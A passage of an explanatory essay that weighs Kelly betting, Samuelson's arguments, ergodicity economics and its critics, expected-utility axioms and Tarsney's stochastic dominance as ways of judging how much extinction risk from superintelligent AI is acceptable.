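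Kelly's rule is for choosing how much to stake. If the only choices are everything and nothing, a Kelly bettor refuses any bet with a chance of total loss, whether the risk is 10% or one in a trillion, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Treating a project as a 100% stake therefore turns Alexander's argument into a strict ruin rule, without the balancing of odds and stakes that makes the Kelly rule attractive to gamblers.

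Several of Alexander's readers denied that AI is a single bet. They saw a chess program, a chatbot and an image generator as separate projects, and society could watch how each turned out before staking more on the next. On this view, the Kelly rule supports developing AI in stages, with larger bets after successes and smaller ones after failures. That works as long as a failure loses only what the developers put into that stage. If a system can kill everyone, building it is an all-in bet, however small the earlier bets were. Going in stages can still help then, but the benefit is the option value of learning more first, which has little to do with the size of the stake.

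Other readers objected that refusing is a bet too, because a civilization that refuses still faces other risks, unlike a gambler who leaves the casino with the remaining money. If the risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1% a year, waiting 20 years carries about a 2% risk. Someone who cared only about surviving those 20 years would therefore build an AI that had a 1% risk of causing extinction and would remove all the other risks. One reader called abstention the true 100% bet. That seems wrong for a pause, because people who wait can usually build later, but closer to right for a ban that nobody could ever lift.

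### Is the Kelly rule just a taste for safety?

Kelly said that his rule had nothing to do with how a gambler values money, and that it used logarithms only because they add up over repeated bets. SimonM's LessWrong post *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility* also argues that the rule is about repeated bets. A reply on the site, *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, argues that every good case for the rule depends at some point on a logarithmic utility function, under which each doubling of wealth is equally valuable.

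The reply is right about the simplest argument, that expected value suits a single bet and Kelly suits many. If the bets are independent and R₁ and R₂ are the factors by which two of them multiply wealth, then

E(R₁ × R₂) = E(R₁) × E(R₂)

A person who wants the largest possible average after two bets should make the average as large as possible in each, and the same holds for any number of bets. So the goal of maximizing the average gives people who would hate to go all in 200 times no reason to go all in once. They object to the linear utility function, and that objection applies from the first bet.

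A subtler defence of the Kelly rule is that, over many rounds, it does give the best typical result, such as the best median. But the median is a dangerous guide to extinction, because a person who ranks gambles by their median ignores the worst 49% of cases. That person would accept one round of Cowen's original game, where the median result is two worlds. Using a lower point in the distribution, such as the 2nd percentile, doesn't solve the problem, because a 1% chance of extinction would still make no difference.

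Future bets can change what money is worth today. If a traveller needs $5 for a bus, $2.50 is useless until someone offers an even double-or-nothing bet, which makes it worth half as much as the fare. The reply discusses, but eventually rejects, the idea that a long enough series of bets might push almost any utility function towards a logarithm in this way. The economist Mossin showed that people with utility functions from a particular family, which includes linear and logarithmic ones, can treat every bet as if it were their last. Repetition changes nothing for them, so it can't turn everybody into a Kelly bettor.

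SimonM's practical point still holds. Few people know their own utility function, and he wanted a way of betting that he could repeat without risking ruin. That is a sensible rule of thumb for money, but a weaker basis for a decision about superintelligence, which might happen only once. *local memes against geometric rationality*, an essay sympathetic to Kelly betting, concedes that optimizing for the long run is hard to justify if only a few rounds are left.

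### Samuelson's lunch bet

The economist Paul Samuelson had attacked both halves of this reasoning decades earlier. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), he described offering some colleagues at lunch a coin-toss bet that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One of them refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would gladly take 100 such bets.

The colleague was thinking of the law of large numbers. With 100 tosses, he would come out ahead if he won at least 34, and the chance of winning fewer is less than 1 in 2,000. But the law makes only the average result per toss more certain. The total becomes less certain, as its standard deviation rises from $150 for one toss to $1,500 for 100, and the greatest possible loss rises from $100 to $10,000.

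Samuelson proved that the colleague's two answers were inconsistent if the colleague was maximizing expected utility and would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach. If he had agreed to two tosses and seen the first, then by assumption he would refuse the second if he could, whatever his wealth was by then. He would therefore prefer one toss to two, and he has already refused one. The same argument extends to three tosses, and so on up to 100.

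The proof also works in the other direction. Somebody who would accept a bet at every level of wealth along the way should accept any finite series of such bets. In Cowen's game, then, repetition can't make a good gamble bad if the gamble stays good after every possible run of wins. It can if the player comes to value further doublings less, and the player should then stop when the next round is no longer worth the risk.

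Samuelson acknowledged that the theorem has limits, since a person who refuses one bet may reasonably accept a long series if a few wins would make later bets acceptable. He also explained that there is safety in numbers when a risk is divided instead of added to, so the colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $1 against $2. Insurers reduce each owner's risk by sharing it among more owners. Humanity can't divide an extinction risk like this, because everybody holds the same share and loses it at the same moment.

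He also criticized the goal of probably coming out ahead. Someone who used it to choose between two options would accept a bet with a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million, which few people could afford and fewer would take. The rule can also produce circular preferences. Let X be a 51% chance of winning $1 and a 49% chance of losing $100. Let Y be doing nothing, and let Z be a 51% chance of losing $1 and a 49% chance of winning $100. X will probably beat Y, and Y will probably beat Z. But if X and Z are independent, Z beats X about 74% of the time, since X does better only when X wins $1 and Z loses $1.

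This bears on the Kelly rule, because the rule's most impressive guarantee is that its followers will almost surely be ahead in the end. Samuelson accepted that guarantee but didn't think it gave him a reason to follow the rule if his own taste for risk was different. In a later essay, *The backward art of investing money*, he held that only people with logarithmic utility should try to maximize long-run growth.

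### The risk of a whole policy

Even people who accept all of Samuelson's points have to add up the risks of everything they plan to do. Aaronson's "Faust parameter" illustrates this. It is the highest chance of existential catastrophe a person would accept so that everybody could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and he thought his own might be as high as 0.02.

Suppose that getting those answers takes 20 successive AI systems, each with an independent 0.5% risk of extinction, and that only the last one provides the answers. Each system's risk is well under the 2% limit, so a person who checks them one at a time will approve all 20 and accept a total risk of 9.5%. Keeping the total within 2% would require each system's risk to be no more than about 0.1%.

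The order of the decisions makes this harder to correct later. Once 16 of the systems exist and nobody has died, the remaining four carry a combined risk of just under 2%, and the whole prize is still to come. Someone with Aaronson's limit should then continue, even though they should have refused to start. Both answers follow from weighing the prize against all the risk that remains at that point. The mistake is to weigh the whole prize against the risk of the first step alone, when the prize comes only after 19 more steps.

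Multiplying survival chances together is correct only if the risks are independent. Suppose researchers think a method of building AI is equally likely to be safe or to give every system a 1% risk of causing extinction. The average risk per system is 0.5%. Building 100 systems then has a 32% chance of ending in extinction, compared with 39% if the risks were independent. Surviving all 100 would also be evidence that the method is safe, lowering the probability that it is dangerous from 50% to 27%. But if later systems are much more capable than earlier ones, survival so far may be little evidence about the risk from the next one.

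The total also includes risks that other people take. If ten laboratories each run an independent 1% risk, humanity faces a risk of about 9.6%, even though each laboratory can truthfully say that its own project adds no more than 1%.

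## What does ergodicity economics claim, and how have economists answered?

Ole Peters, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann and their colleagues reject Samuelson's view that only people with logarithmic utility should aim for long-run growth. They argue, in a programme called ergodicity economics, that everyone should, and that the function a person should average depends on how their wealth changes over time rather than on their taste for risk.

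### How the method works

In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou (2026) start from the rule that a person comparing two gambles that go on indefinitely should choose the one that will almost certainly leave them richer if they wait long enough. To apply this rule, Peters and Adamou look for an increasing function of wealth, v(x), whose changes from round to round are ergodic, which they call the ergodicity transformation. If such a function exists, the gamble with the higher expected change in v will almost certainly leave the person richer in the long run.

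Suppose each round adds a random amount s to a person's wealth, independently and with the same odds every time. After n rounds, the average change per round is

(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_n) / n

By the law of large numbers, this approaches E(s), the expected change in a single round. The two averages are already equal, so no transformation is needed and v(x) = x. For additive gambles, the method is the same as maximizing expected value.

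Now suppose each round multiplies wealth by a random factor m. The change in dollars is (m − 1)x, which depends on how much the person has by then, so the dollar changes in different rounds don't have the same distribution. Logarithms solve this problem by turning the product into a sum:

ln x_n − ln x₀ = ln m₁ + ln m₂ + … + ln m_n

Each term on the right has the same distribution. Dividing by n gives an average that approaches E(ln m), so v(x) = ln x. For multiplicative gambles, the method is the same as maximizing expected logarithmic utility, which is also what the Kelly rule does.

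This can change whether a person should take a bet, even if the first round is the same. A person with $100 might be offered a coin toss that wins them $50 or loses them $40. If every later toss has the same dollar stakes, and they can borrow through a losing streak, they gain an average of $5 a toss and should play. If each later toss instead wins them 50% or loses them 40% of whatever they have, this is the coin game from earlier, and they should refuse.

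Peters and Adamou extend the method to many other processes. For wealth that changes continuously, the slope of v at any level of wealth is inversely proportional to the size of the random fluctuations at that level.

| Size of the fluctuations | Transformation | Attitude to risk |
|---|---|---|
| The same at every level of wealth | x | Neutral |
| Proportional to the square root of wealth | √x | Cautious |
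| Proportional to wealth | ln x | More cautious |
| Shrinking exponentially as wealth rises | eˣ | Risk-seeking |

They also prove, conversely, that any utility function with a smooth enough inverse is growth-optimal for some process. An investor who seems cautious to an economist may therefore have ordinary goals in a volatile environment.

The programme began with the St. Petersburg game. In *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*, Peters replaced utility with a time average and arrived at the formula that Bernoulli had based on logarithmic utility. If the prizes start at $1, it implies that a person with $500 should pay at most about $5.48 to play. (Non-ergodicity also appears in a separate argument by Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, that machines can't model non-ergodic systems and so can't reach general intelligence, which is about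 what AI can do and not about how to choose between risks.)

### Does expected utility assume ergodicity?

Peters has repeatedly accused economists of assuming that expected values show what happens to a person over time. In May 2025 the programme's blog, Ergodicity economics, turned this charge into the slogan "Expected-utility maximizers don't maximize utility", which Peters and Adamou repeat in their paper. Their example is a player with linear utility who accepts the multiplicative coin game. This player maximizes expected utility but will almost certainly lose utility in the long run.

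Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, answered that expected utility makes no assumption about time. It ranks probability distributions over outcomes, even for a choice made only once. The theory doesn't require anyone to receive the average outcome, which addresses Peters's complaint that he can't harvest what happens to his "multiverse clones". A person deciding whether to carry an umbrella imagines both rain and sunshine, although only one will happen. The usual justifications of expected utility rest on axioms about consistent preferences and don't involve ergodicity. On this account, only Peters's own method needs an ergodic quantity.

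They also devised an example in which maximizing the growth rate is a terrible choice. A person starts with $10,000 and picks one of two processes to run for three rounds. Process A divides their wealth by 1,000 every round, which leaves them with a thousandth of a cent at the end. Process B multiplies their wealth by 10 with a probability of 99.99% and by 10^(−200,000) otherwise, so they have a 99.97% chance of finishing with $10 million. Measured in powers of ten, the average growth per round is −3 for A and about −19 for B. Maximizing growth therefore means choosing A, which almost nobody would do.

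Someone who chose B would probably still be ahead after more than 6,900 rounds, which weakens the reply a defender could make that three rounds are not the long run. Doctor and colleagues point out that smaller probabilities and larger losses produce the same result for any finite number of rounds, so the long run may be longer than anybody will live. The example also shows a risk in using growth rates to judge catastrophic risks, since a 0.01% chance of a near-total loss outweighs everything else in the calculation.

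Peters responded in *Reply to: Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (2020), in the same journal, *Nature Physics*. The economist Roger Farmer raised a related objection in *The Peters Paradox*, arguing that the rising and falling curves in Peters's illustrations have "nothing to do with ergodicity". The rising curve shows the logarithm of an average over many sequences, and the falling curve shows the logarithm of a single sequence. In the coin game, the logarithm of the average factor is +0.049 and the average of the logarithms is −0.053. Rao (2021), in *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?*, called the method a heuristic that maximizes some utility functions but not others.

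Peters is nevertheless right that unlikely histories can dominate an expected value. *The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner, 2025) shows that this is normal for people who maximize expected utility over a long horizon. The paper begins with a standard family of utility functions with a single risk-aversion coefficient, which is 0 for linear utility, 1 for logarithmic utility and higher for greater caution. Applied to a long run of the coin game, its result means that a person with a coefficient of 0 cares mainly about histories with about 71% heads, while a person with a coefficient of 2 cares mainly about histories with about 29% heads. Only a person with logarithmic utility can concentrate on the typical history, which has half heads and half tails.

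Eden and colleagues mention population growth as one application, where ruin means extinction. They don't say whether people ought to care so much about unlikely histories. That question is about values, and the coin game can't settle it. Someone who accepts the game because they value a tiny chance of a vast fortune has made no mathematical error.

### Can anyone test it?

Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, made a harsher accusation, that the programme had produced no falsifiable implications. However, Toda's own comparison of the two theories includes one. An investor divides money between a safe asset with return r and a risky asset with expected return μ and volatility σ. The share of wealth to put in the risky asset is

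(μ − r)/σ² to maximize long-run growth

(μ − r)/(γσ²) to maximize expected utility

where γ is the risk-aversion coefficient. If the risky asset returns 5 percentage points more than the safe one and has a volatility of 20%, growth-maximizers should all invest 125% of their wealth, borrowing the extra quarter. A more cautious investor with a γ of 2.5 would invest 50%. The theories agree only if γ is 1, and researchers can check what investors do, as Toda acknowledges.

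Toda's better objection is that the programme is incomplete. Economists can write down and solve the problem of an investor who lives for three periods, earns an uncertain income and has to decide how much to spend in each period, but Toda saw no sign of how growth maximization would apply. Doctor and colleagues had a similar worry, because people want money at particular times, such as when they are raising children, and not just to be as rich as possible at the end.

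The best-known test is an experiment in Copenhagen, which Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021) reported in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*. On each of two days, they gave 18 participants 1,000 Danish kroner (about $155) each. On one day, each image in a set added or subtracted up to 428 kroner, while on the other, each image in a different set multiplied the participant's money by a factor between about a half and about two. Participants first learned what each image did by watching it change their balance. Then, in a brain scanner, they made 312 choices between pairs of gambles, without seeing the results as they went along. Each gamble gave an even chance of one of two images. At the end of the day, the researchers picked ten of the chosen gambles at random and applied them to the participant's money.

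If people maximize growth, their risk-aversion coefficient should be 0 on the additive day and 1 on the multiplicative day. The most likely values were 0.15 and 1.15. The coefficient rose by an average of 1.001 from the additive day to the multiplicative day, with a 95% interval from 0.83 to 1.17, and every participant's coefficients were closer to the predicted pattern than to being the same on both days. Two standard models with fixed preferences fitted the choices much worse.

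The evidence is weaker from the 25 choices a day on which linear and logarithmic utility disagree. On the multiplicative day, participants picked the logarithmic option 72% of the time, as ergodicity economics predicts. On the additive day, the theory predicts that they would prefer the linear option, but they picked the logarithmic one 49% of the time.

Doctor and colleagues, who discussed a preliminary version, objected that the analysis treated every gamble as if the participant received its result immediately. They argued that expected utility should apply to the final sum, which was all that participants received. That sum depended on ten unknown gambles out of 312 and was kept within fixed limits. Doctor and colleagues also thought that multiplicative changes are harder to judge, and that people may choose more cautiously when they are unsure of the odds. Meder and colleagues found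 no sign that participants had learned the multiplicative images less well, but the 2,000-kroner cap on each day's payout could still have made large multiplicative gains less attractive.

The experiment shows that the theory can make a precise prediction that might have failed, which is enough to answer the charge of pseudoscience. It doesn't show that people should maximize growth. Meder and colleagues limit their claim to these participants and to money inside the game. Nobody on the multiplicative day could lose everything in one round. The programme's blog reported on a simpler experiment of the same kind in Brussels in February 2025.

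### One long gamble or a single bet?

A further exchange in *Econ Journal Watch* included Ford and Kay's *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2023), which described the programme as traditional growth maximization with a "new metaphysical justification". They argued that any general theory of choice under uncertainty has to include psychology, which Peters wants to leave out.

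Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and nine colleagues, including Peters, answered in the same journal with *Reply to “The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty”* (2023). They took Ford and Kay to be saying that ergodicity economics evades the problem because it works only where no measurable uncertainty remains, and replied that uncertainty is large wherever the model operates. They also cited laboratory results as proof that the two theories make different predictions. In *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics* (2024), Ford and Kay said that Hulme and his colleagues had misread them and left their criticism unanswered.

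The coin game suggests that each side has a point about uncertainty. After 10,000 rounds, the growth rate is very close to −0.053 a round, with a standard deviation of only 0.005. But wealth is still very uncertain. A player who is one standard deviation luckier than the median has about 10^20 times as much money as the median player, though both have lost practically everything. Hulme and colleagues are therefore right that a great deal of uncertainty remains, but the method ranks gambles without taking it into account. For example, a coin toss that doubles or halves a person's fortune has an average growth rate of zero, the same as leaving the money alone. The method therefore ranks the two options equally, even though a cautious person and a bold one could reasonably disagree about whether to take the bet.

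Ford raised another difficulty on the Effective Altruism Forum, in reply to a proposal to use expected value for one-off decisions and ergodicity economics for multiplicative ones. Any finite series of multiplicative bets can be rewritten as one bet. Two rounds of the coin game, for example, are the same as a single bet with a 25% chance of losing 64%, a 50% chance of losing 10% and a 25% chance of gaining 125%. Someone following the proposal would accept this as a one-off bet, because its expected gain is 10.25%, but reject it as two multiplicative rounds, because its growth rate is negative, even though the outcomes and their probabilities are identical.

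Peters and Adamou accept something close to this result. In their theory, a gamble has no growth rate until somebody specifies how it repeats, and the same person will value it differently if the repetition changes. They note that expected-utility theorists would call this irrational, but they see it as a sensible response to different circumstances. Their defence is reasonable for an investor who will make thousands of similar decisions, but much less helpful to someone who has to decide once.

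Ford also asked what counts as ruin. A gambler with an edge who brings limited cash to a casino may lose it early and have to stop for the night. Running out of cash is an absorbing state for that evening, but it would be strange if the gambler needed an entirely different theory of choice because they couldn't get more money that night.

### Why the criterion can't rank extinction risks

The coin game never takes wealth all the way to zero. Extinction does. Suppose a civilization grows by a factor m in each round it survives and has a probability p of going extinct. Its average logarithmic growth is

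(1 − p) ln m + p ln 0 = −∞

for any p above zero. A risk of 0.001% and a risk of 50% therefore get the same score. If each round is a year, the civilization with the smaller risk will last 100,000 years on average and the other will last two.

Peters and Adamou's original rule, which is to choose whatever will almost certainly leave you ahead in the long run, contains no logarithm, but it can't separate these civilizations either. Both will almost certainly be extinct in the end, so neither will be ahead. A different transformation wouldn't help, because the method requires changes in v to keep the same distribution over time, and v stops changing after extinction. In an example where v has a lower limit, Peters and Adamou calculate the distribution of wealth by keeping only the histories that never reach the limit. Doing the same for extinction would mean discarding every history in which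 it happens.

A risk that people run only once causes a different problem. Suppose building superintelligent AI carries a probability q of extinction, after which any survivors grow faster and face no more danger. Building it leaves humanity ahead with probability 1 − q, and refusing to build it leaves humanity ahead with probability q. Unless q is practically zero or one, neither option is almost certain to leave humanity ahead, so the rule gives no answer. Peters had doubted in 2010 that anyone ever faces a truly isolated decision, asking, "Does the individual making the decision die immediately after the event?" Extinction would kill the people who made the decision, so this one could be truly isolated.

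This makes the criterion nearly useless for comparing AI policies. If a licensing system cut the yearly extinction risk from 1% to 0.1%, the value of the future in the earlier model would rise from 100v to 1,000v. Under the growth criterion, the score is minus infinity with or without licensing, and also under a complete ban on AI if any other extinction risk remains. A strict ruin rule would at least favour removing avoidable risks. Someone who cites ergodicity to support a pause must also assume that a lower chance of extinction is better, and that assumption makes the appeal to ergodicity unnecessary.

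One possible fix is to give ruin a small positive value instead of zero. In *Boundary-Induced Apparent Risk Aversion in Nonergodic Multiplicative Growth*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2026) study an investor who has to stop when wealth falls to a threshold and keeps a residual sum. In their continuous-time model, the investor should stake less than the Kelly stake whenever the threshold is within reach. For a bet with a Kelly stake of 10%, an investor who starts with 2.7 times the threshold and has no time limit should stake about 6.8%.

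With a long enough horizon, however, the best stake doesn't depend on how bad ruin is. The loss from ruin happens once, while the gains from growth keep accumulating, so the investor maximizes the growth rate multiplied by the chance of never being ruined. If humanity can grow safely at 2% a year or build an AI that raises growth to 3% forever, building it gives the higher product at any one-time extinction risk below a third.

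Over a shorter horizon, the result depends on the number used in place of zero. Over 100 years, if extinction counts as leaving one eight-billionth of the world's present value, or roughly one person's share, the highest acceptable risk is about 4%. If it counts as leaving 10^(−100) of the present value, the limit falls to 0.4%. Both substitutes are practically zero, and the theory of ergodicity gives no reason to prefer either, so Kirk's complaint about arbitrary payoffs after an irreversible failure is justified here.

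The repaired criterion also averages over histories in which humanity survives and histories in which it dies out, which makes it an ensemble average. Zhang and colleagues state that their model remains within expected utility theory.

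## Is averaging over possible outcomes wrong when there is only one civilization?

The growth criterion can't rank extinction risks, but Peters's objection to averaging over copies doesn't depend on that criterion. Suppose an AI project has a 90% chance of doubling the value of humanity's future and a 10% chance of ending it. On average, the project leaves 1.8 times the value now at stake. But humanity will end up with either twice that value or nothing, and there are no other Earths whose gains could offset a loss here. According to the single-trajectory argument, the average can't guide the decision because nobody will experience it.

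In *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*, Peters (2011) writes that the ensemble average assumes "an infinite number of parallel universes". Because we can sample only one universe, he places the burden of proof on whoever uses an expected value. They could justify it if many participants agreed to pool their winnings, or if the process were ergodic, meaning that the average also describes one history over time. Neither condition holds for humanity's choice about superintelligence.

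The fact that nobody will experience the average doesn't mean that nobody should choose by it. As Peters himself recounts, Pascal and Fermat introduced expected values in 1654 to settle how players should divide the stakes of an abandoned game. Suppose two players put in $50 each for the best of three throws, and one leads 1–0 when they have to stop. The leader has a 75% chance of winning, so should get $75. Neither player could have won exactly that amount by playing on, but it is still a sensible answer to a question about a single game.

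Rao answers the remark about universes much as Doctor and colleagues did with their umbrella example. In a bet on a cricket match between two evenly matched teams, the 50% probability can simply measure the bettor's confidence in each result.

How strong the argument is depends on the reason for maximizing expected value or expected utility. People give three main reasons: it gives the best results in the long run, it follows from having consistent preferences, and it can improve the odds of reaching any given level of value, given enough uncertainty about the rest of the universe.

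### The long run

By the law of large numbers, someone who takes many independent bets of the same kind will almost certainly average close to the expected value per bet. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) describes a bet that is equally likely to save two lives or cost one, so its expected value is half a life saved. Someone who takes it 1,000 times can expect to save a net 500 lives, with a standard deviation of 47, so the chance of doing more harm than good is practically zero.

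The long-run argument for maximizing expected value fails for a gamble that humanity takes only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same objection about choosing a career or a spouse, and adds that the argument requires independent bets. Extinction violates that condition because no bets can follow it. Tarsney reports a general consensus that long-run arguments fail even for ordinary decisions, partly because the standard ones assume an infinite series of bets.

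Zhao gives a more careful version of this argument in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*. Zhao argues that every moral decision belongs to a larger series, and that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to maximize expected value consistently throughout the series. That is plausible for a doctor or a donor. But adding a single 10% risk of killing eight billion people to a series of 1,000 small bets raises the standard deviation of the total from 47 lives to 2.4 billion, and the small bets can't offset it.

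### Consistent preferences

The usual modern defence of expected utility doesn't mention repetition. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about people whose preferences between lotteries satisfy four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
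- Independence: if they prefer A to B, they also prefer a chance of A to the same chance of B when the rest of the lottery is identical.
- Continuity: if they prefer A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is better than B, and some other mixture is worse.

The theorem shows that such a person ranks lotteries as if by their expected utility. The utilities are fixed except for the choice of a zero point and a unit.

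Suppose extinction has a utility of 0 and a flourishing future with AI has a utility of 1. If an official would accept up to a 10% risk of extinction to replace the status quo with that future, the status quo has a utility of 0.9. Now consider a slower project with a 50% chance of the flourishing future, a 46% chance of leaving things as they are and a 4% chance of extinction. Its expected utility is 0.5 + 0.46 × 0.9, or 0.914, so the official should accept it. If the extinction risk were 6% and the chance of no change 44%, its expected utility would be 0.896, and the official should refuse.

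The axioms behind expected utility don't require a choice to be repeated. A critic who objects that there is only one civilization would therefore have to say which axiom becomes unreasonable when people choose only once. Independence seems the most likely candidate, since it concerns how one possible outcome bears on another. Suppose officials prefer a safe plan for AI to a fast one, then learn that an asteroid has a 50% chance of destroying the Earth before either plan begins. The choice of plan matters only if the asteroid misses, and in that case the officials face their original choice. Independence requires them to keep preferring the safe plan, which seems just as reasonable when there is only one Earth as it would if there were many.

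The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of rivals to expected utility theory doesn't include having only one history among the theory's four major challenges, which it lists as infinite or unbounded value, goods that people can't compare, imprecise probabilities, and risk aversion.

Extinction does make the axioms somewhat harder to accept. A strict ruin rule violates continuity, because it allows no risk of extinction, however small. Leonard Savage's later theorem derives probabilities from a person's preferences, which would be useful for AI, where experts disagree about the probabilities. But it assumes that for every outcome, there is an act that would produce it in all circumstances. Critics point out that this requires an act that brings everyone total bliss even if a meteor has wiped out the human race.

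The theorem also gives only limited support to defenders of expected *value*. The official in the example accepts at most a 10% risk. Someone who thinks the flourishing future is worth exactly twice the status quo, and whose utility is proportional to value, would accept a risk of nearly 50%. Both satisfy the axioms. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains, even a utilitarian who cares only about total welfare can use any utility function that rises with total welfare. Tarsney notes that the axioms don't even require someone to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving ten.

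### Uncertainty about the rest of the universe

Tarsney tries to fill this gap with a much weaker principle, stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates a ticket that pays $1 if it lands heads. The $2 ticket loses on heads, but it has the same chance of winning at least $1 and a better chance of winning $2. Almost every theory of rational choice rules out taking a dominated option.

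The bet that saves two lives or loses one doesn't dominate doing nothing, because doing nothing guarantees that nobody dies. But if the decision-maker cares about the total value in the universe and is very unsure what that total is, doing nothing no longer guarantees any particular total.

For any total x, the bet helps to reach x if the universe would otherwise fall short by up to two lives and the bet wins. It hurts if the universe would otherwise exceed x by less than one life and the bet loses. The first range is twice as wide as the second, so the bet raises the chance of reaching x unless totals just above x are much more likely than totals just below it. Tarsney shows that the bet raises this chance for every x if the probability density never changes by more than a factor of two over a distance of three lives. Under that condition, even a very cautious person should take the bet.

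The uncertainty doesn't need to be large for small bets. Tarsney considers someone who is 95% sure that the background total lies within 500 lives of zero, following a bell-like Laplace distribution. If a bet has a 50% chance of losing one life, expected value favours it when the chance of saving two lives exceeds 25%, and it becomes dominant at 25.2%. If the prize is 2,000 lives, expected value requires a chance of only 0.025%, while dominance requires 0.3%. The principle therefore supports ordinary bets almost as strongly as expected value does, but gives people more freedom to refuse long shots.

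A thought experiment makes this less strange. Methuselah is the only conscious being who will ever exist, and he will make only one choice, between 100 happy years for certain and a 10% chance of 1,500. Tarsney thinks either choice is reasonable. Then Methuselah learns that a box will add or subtract a random number of years, typically in the thousands. The gamble now gives him a better chance of reaching any total he might care about, including 100 years, so he should take it, even though he still has only one life and one choice.

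Extinction involves far larger stakes than these bets. Take the earlier AI system that either doubles the value of the future or ends it, with an extinction risk of q. Let D be the value of the future without AI, and let w be the width of the range that contains the middle half of the Laplace distribution for value elsewhere. Building the system dominates never building it if

(1 − q)/q > 4^(D/w)

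Expected value favours building it whenever q is below 50%. The limit for dominance depends on w:

| Uncertainty about value elsewhere (w) | Highest extinction risk at which building AI is dominant |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the value of humanity's future | About 1 in a million |
| Equal to the value of humanity's future | 20% |
| 10 times the value of humanity's future | 46.5% |
| 100 times the value of humanity's future | 49.7% |

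Tarsney suggests that w is at least a billion lives and probably much more. At the present population and a 0.1% yearly extinction risk, humanity's future contains about 100 billion lives. If w were a billion, the gamble would be dominant only at risks below about one in 10^60. If w were 10 trillion, even very cautious people would have to accept a risk of almost 50%, which counts against the hope that a universe full of other civilizations would make caution easier to justify.

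This defence of expected value works even if there are no other Earths, but it requires great uncertainty about value somewhere beyond our control. The value elsewhere must also add to the value at stake here and be independent of the choice. A hostile AI that might spread to other inhabited planets would violate independence. People who care only about human beings can't use the argument in this form, because human extinction would leave none of the value they care about.

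Tarsney goes further and proposes that rationality requires only avoiding dominated options. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls this absurd because it leaves the choice undetermined whenever neither option dominates, and prefers dominance as a backup for cases where expected values fail. The table supports the criticism. Under Tarsney's rule, someone whose w is a tenth of the value of humanity's future would get no advice about extinction risks between one in a million and 50%, a range that includes nearly every published estimate for AI.

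### A single history may be too short

The single-trajectory argument counts at least as strongly against time averages. A time average describes a real history only if that history is long enough, and Peters accepts that a system needs time to explore the relevant range of its behaviour. *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* assumes that players can face equivalent lotteries as often as they like, and says that its method "does not apply" otherwise.

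Humanity may go through only one transition to superintelligent AI. If so, the share of such transitions that end in extinction will be either 0% or 100%, even if the risk beforehand was 10%. Similarly, no history will contain 1.8 times the value of the present future.

Peters can derive a time average from a single round by dividing it into many short intervals and letting each possible result act for its share of them. In the coin game, a player's wealth grows at the rate for heads during half of the intervals and shrinks at the rate for tails during the other half, which gives the typical factor of 0.949. For the AI project, humanity would have to be extinct for a tenth of the time and flourish for the rest, but it cannot flourish again after extinction.

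Time averages therefore involve imaginary histories too. Rao points out that the cricket bettor would have to imagine the same match being played over and over, with only the bettor's wealth carried forward, and finds this stranger than imagining two results of one match. A defender could reply that AI is one of many dangerous technologies that humanity will face, so the relevant history is long. But those technologies will have different risks and benefits, and humanity will face the later ones only if it survives the earlier ones. Expected value already deals with both problems by multiplying the chances of survival.

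### A hundred civilizations or one

A single civilization with a 10% risk of extinction does face a different pattern of possible losses than 100 equally large civilizations with the same combined size, each with an independent 10% risk.

| | 100 civilizations | One civilization |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 10% | 10% |
| Standard deviation of the loss | 3% | 30% |
| Chance of losing nothing | 0.003% | 90% |
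| Chance of losing at least a fifth | 0.2% | 10% |
| Chance of losing everything | 1 in 10^100 | 1 in 10 |

If every civilization's loss counts separately and equally, the two cases have the same expected loss. Many people would much prefer the 100 civilizations, and one good reason is that survivors can resettle empty worlds. Suppose each of the 100 worlds would otherwise have 1,000 good years ahead, and resettling one takes 300 years. Each extinction then removes 300 good years instead of 1,000, so the expected loss falls from 10,000 world-years to about 3,000. A single civilization has nobody to resettle it, so its expected loss stays at 10,000. Expected value therefore favours the 100 civilizations once resettlement is included, without any extra penalty for ruin.

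The chance of total loss depends on whether a failure spreads beyond where it happens. Adding planets makes total loss less likely, but adding laboratories on the same planet makes it more likely, because any one of them could kill everyone. For extra planets to help, their risks must also be independent. If all 100 civilizations adopt the same AI design, and there is a 10% chance that the design is lethal, the chance of losing everything is 10%, the same as for a single civilization.

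The people at risk may have no selfish reason to care about this pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that giving one random person out of n a benefit for certain is worse for each of them than a 1 in n chance that all n people get a slightly larger benefit. The same reasoning works for harms. If one policy is certain to kill a random 10% of the population and another has a 9.9% chance of killing everybody, each person is slightly safer under the second.

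The case against the all-or-nothing policy has to rest on something besides the survival chances of people alive now, such as later generations or shared achievements. Counting later generations makes a large difference. If eight billion people are alive now and the whole future contains 100 billion lives, killing a random 10% of the people alive now loses 800 million lives, provided the population recovers quickly. The all-or-nothing policy loses 9.9 billion lives in expectation, about 12 times as many, although each living person's risk is slightly lower.

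### Would real copies help?

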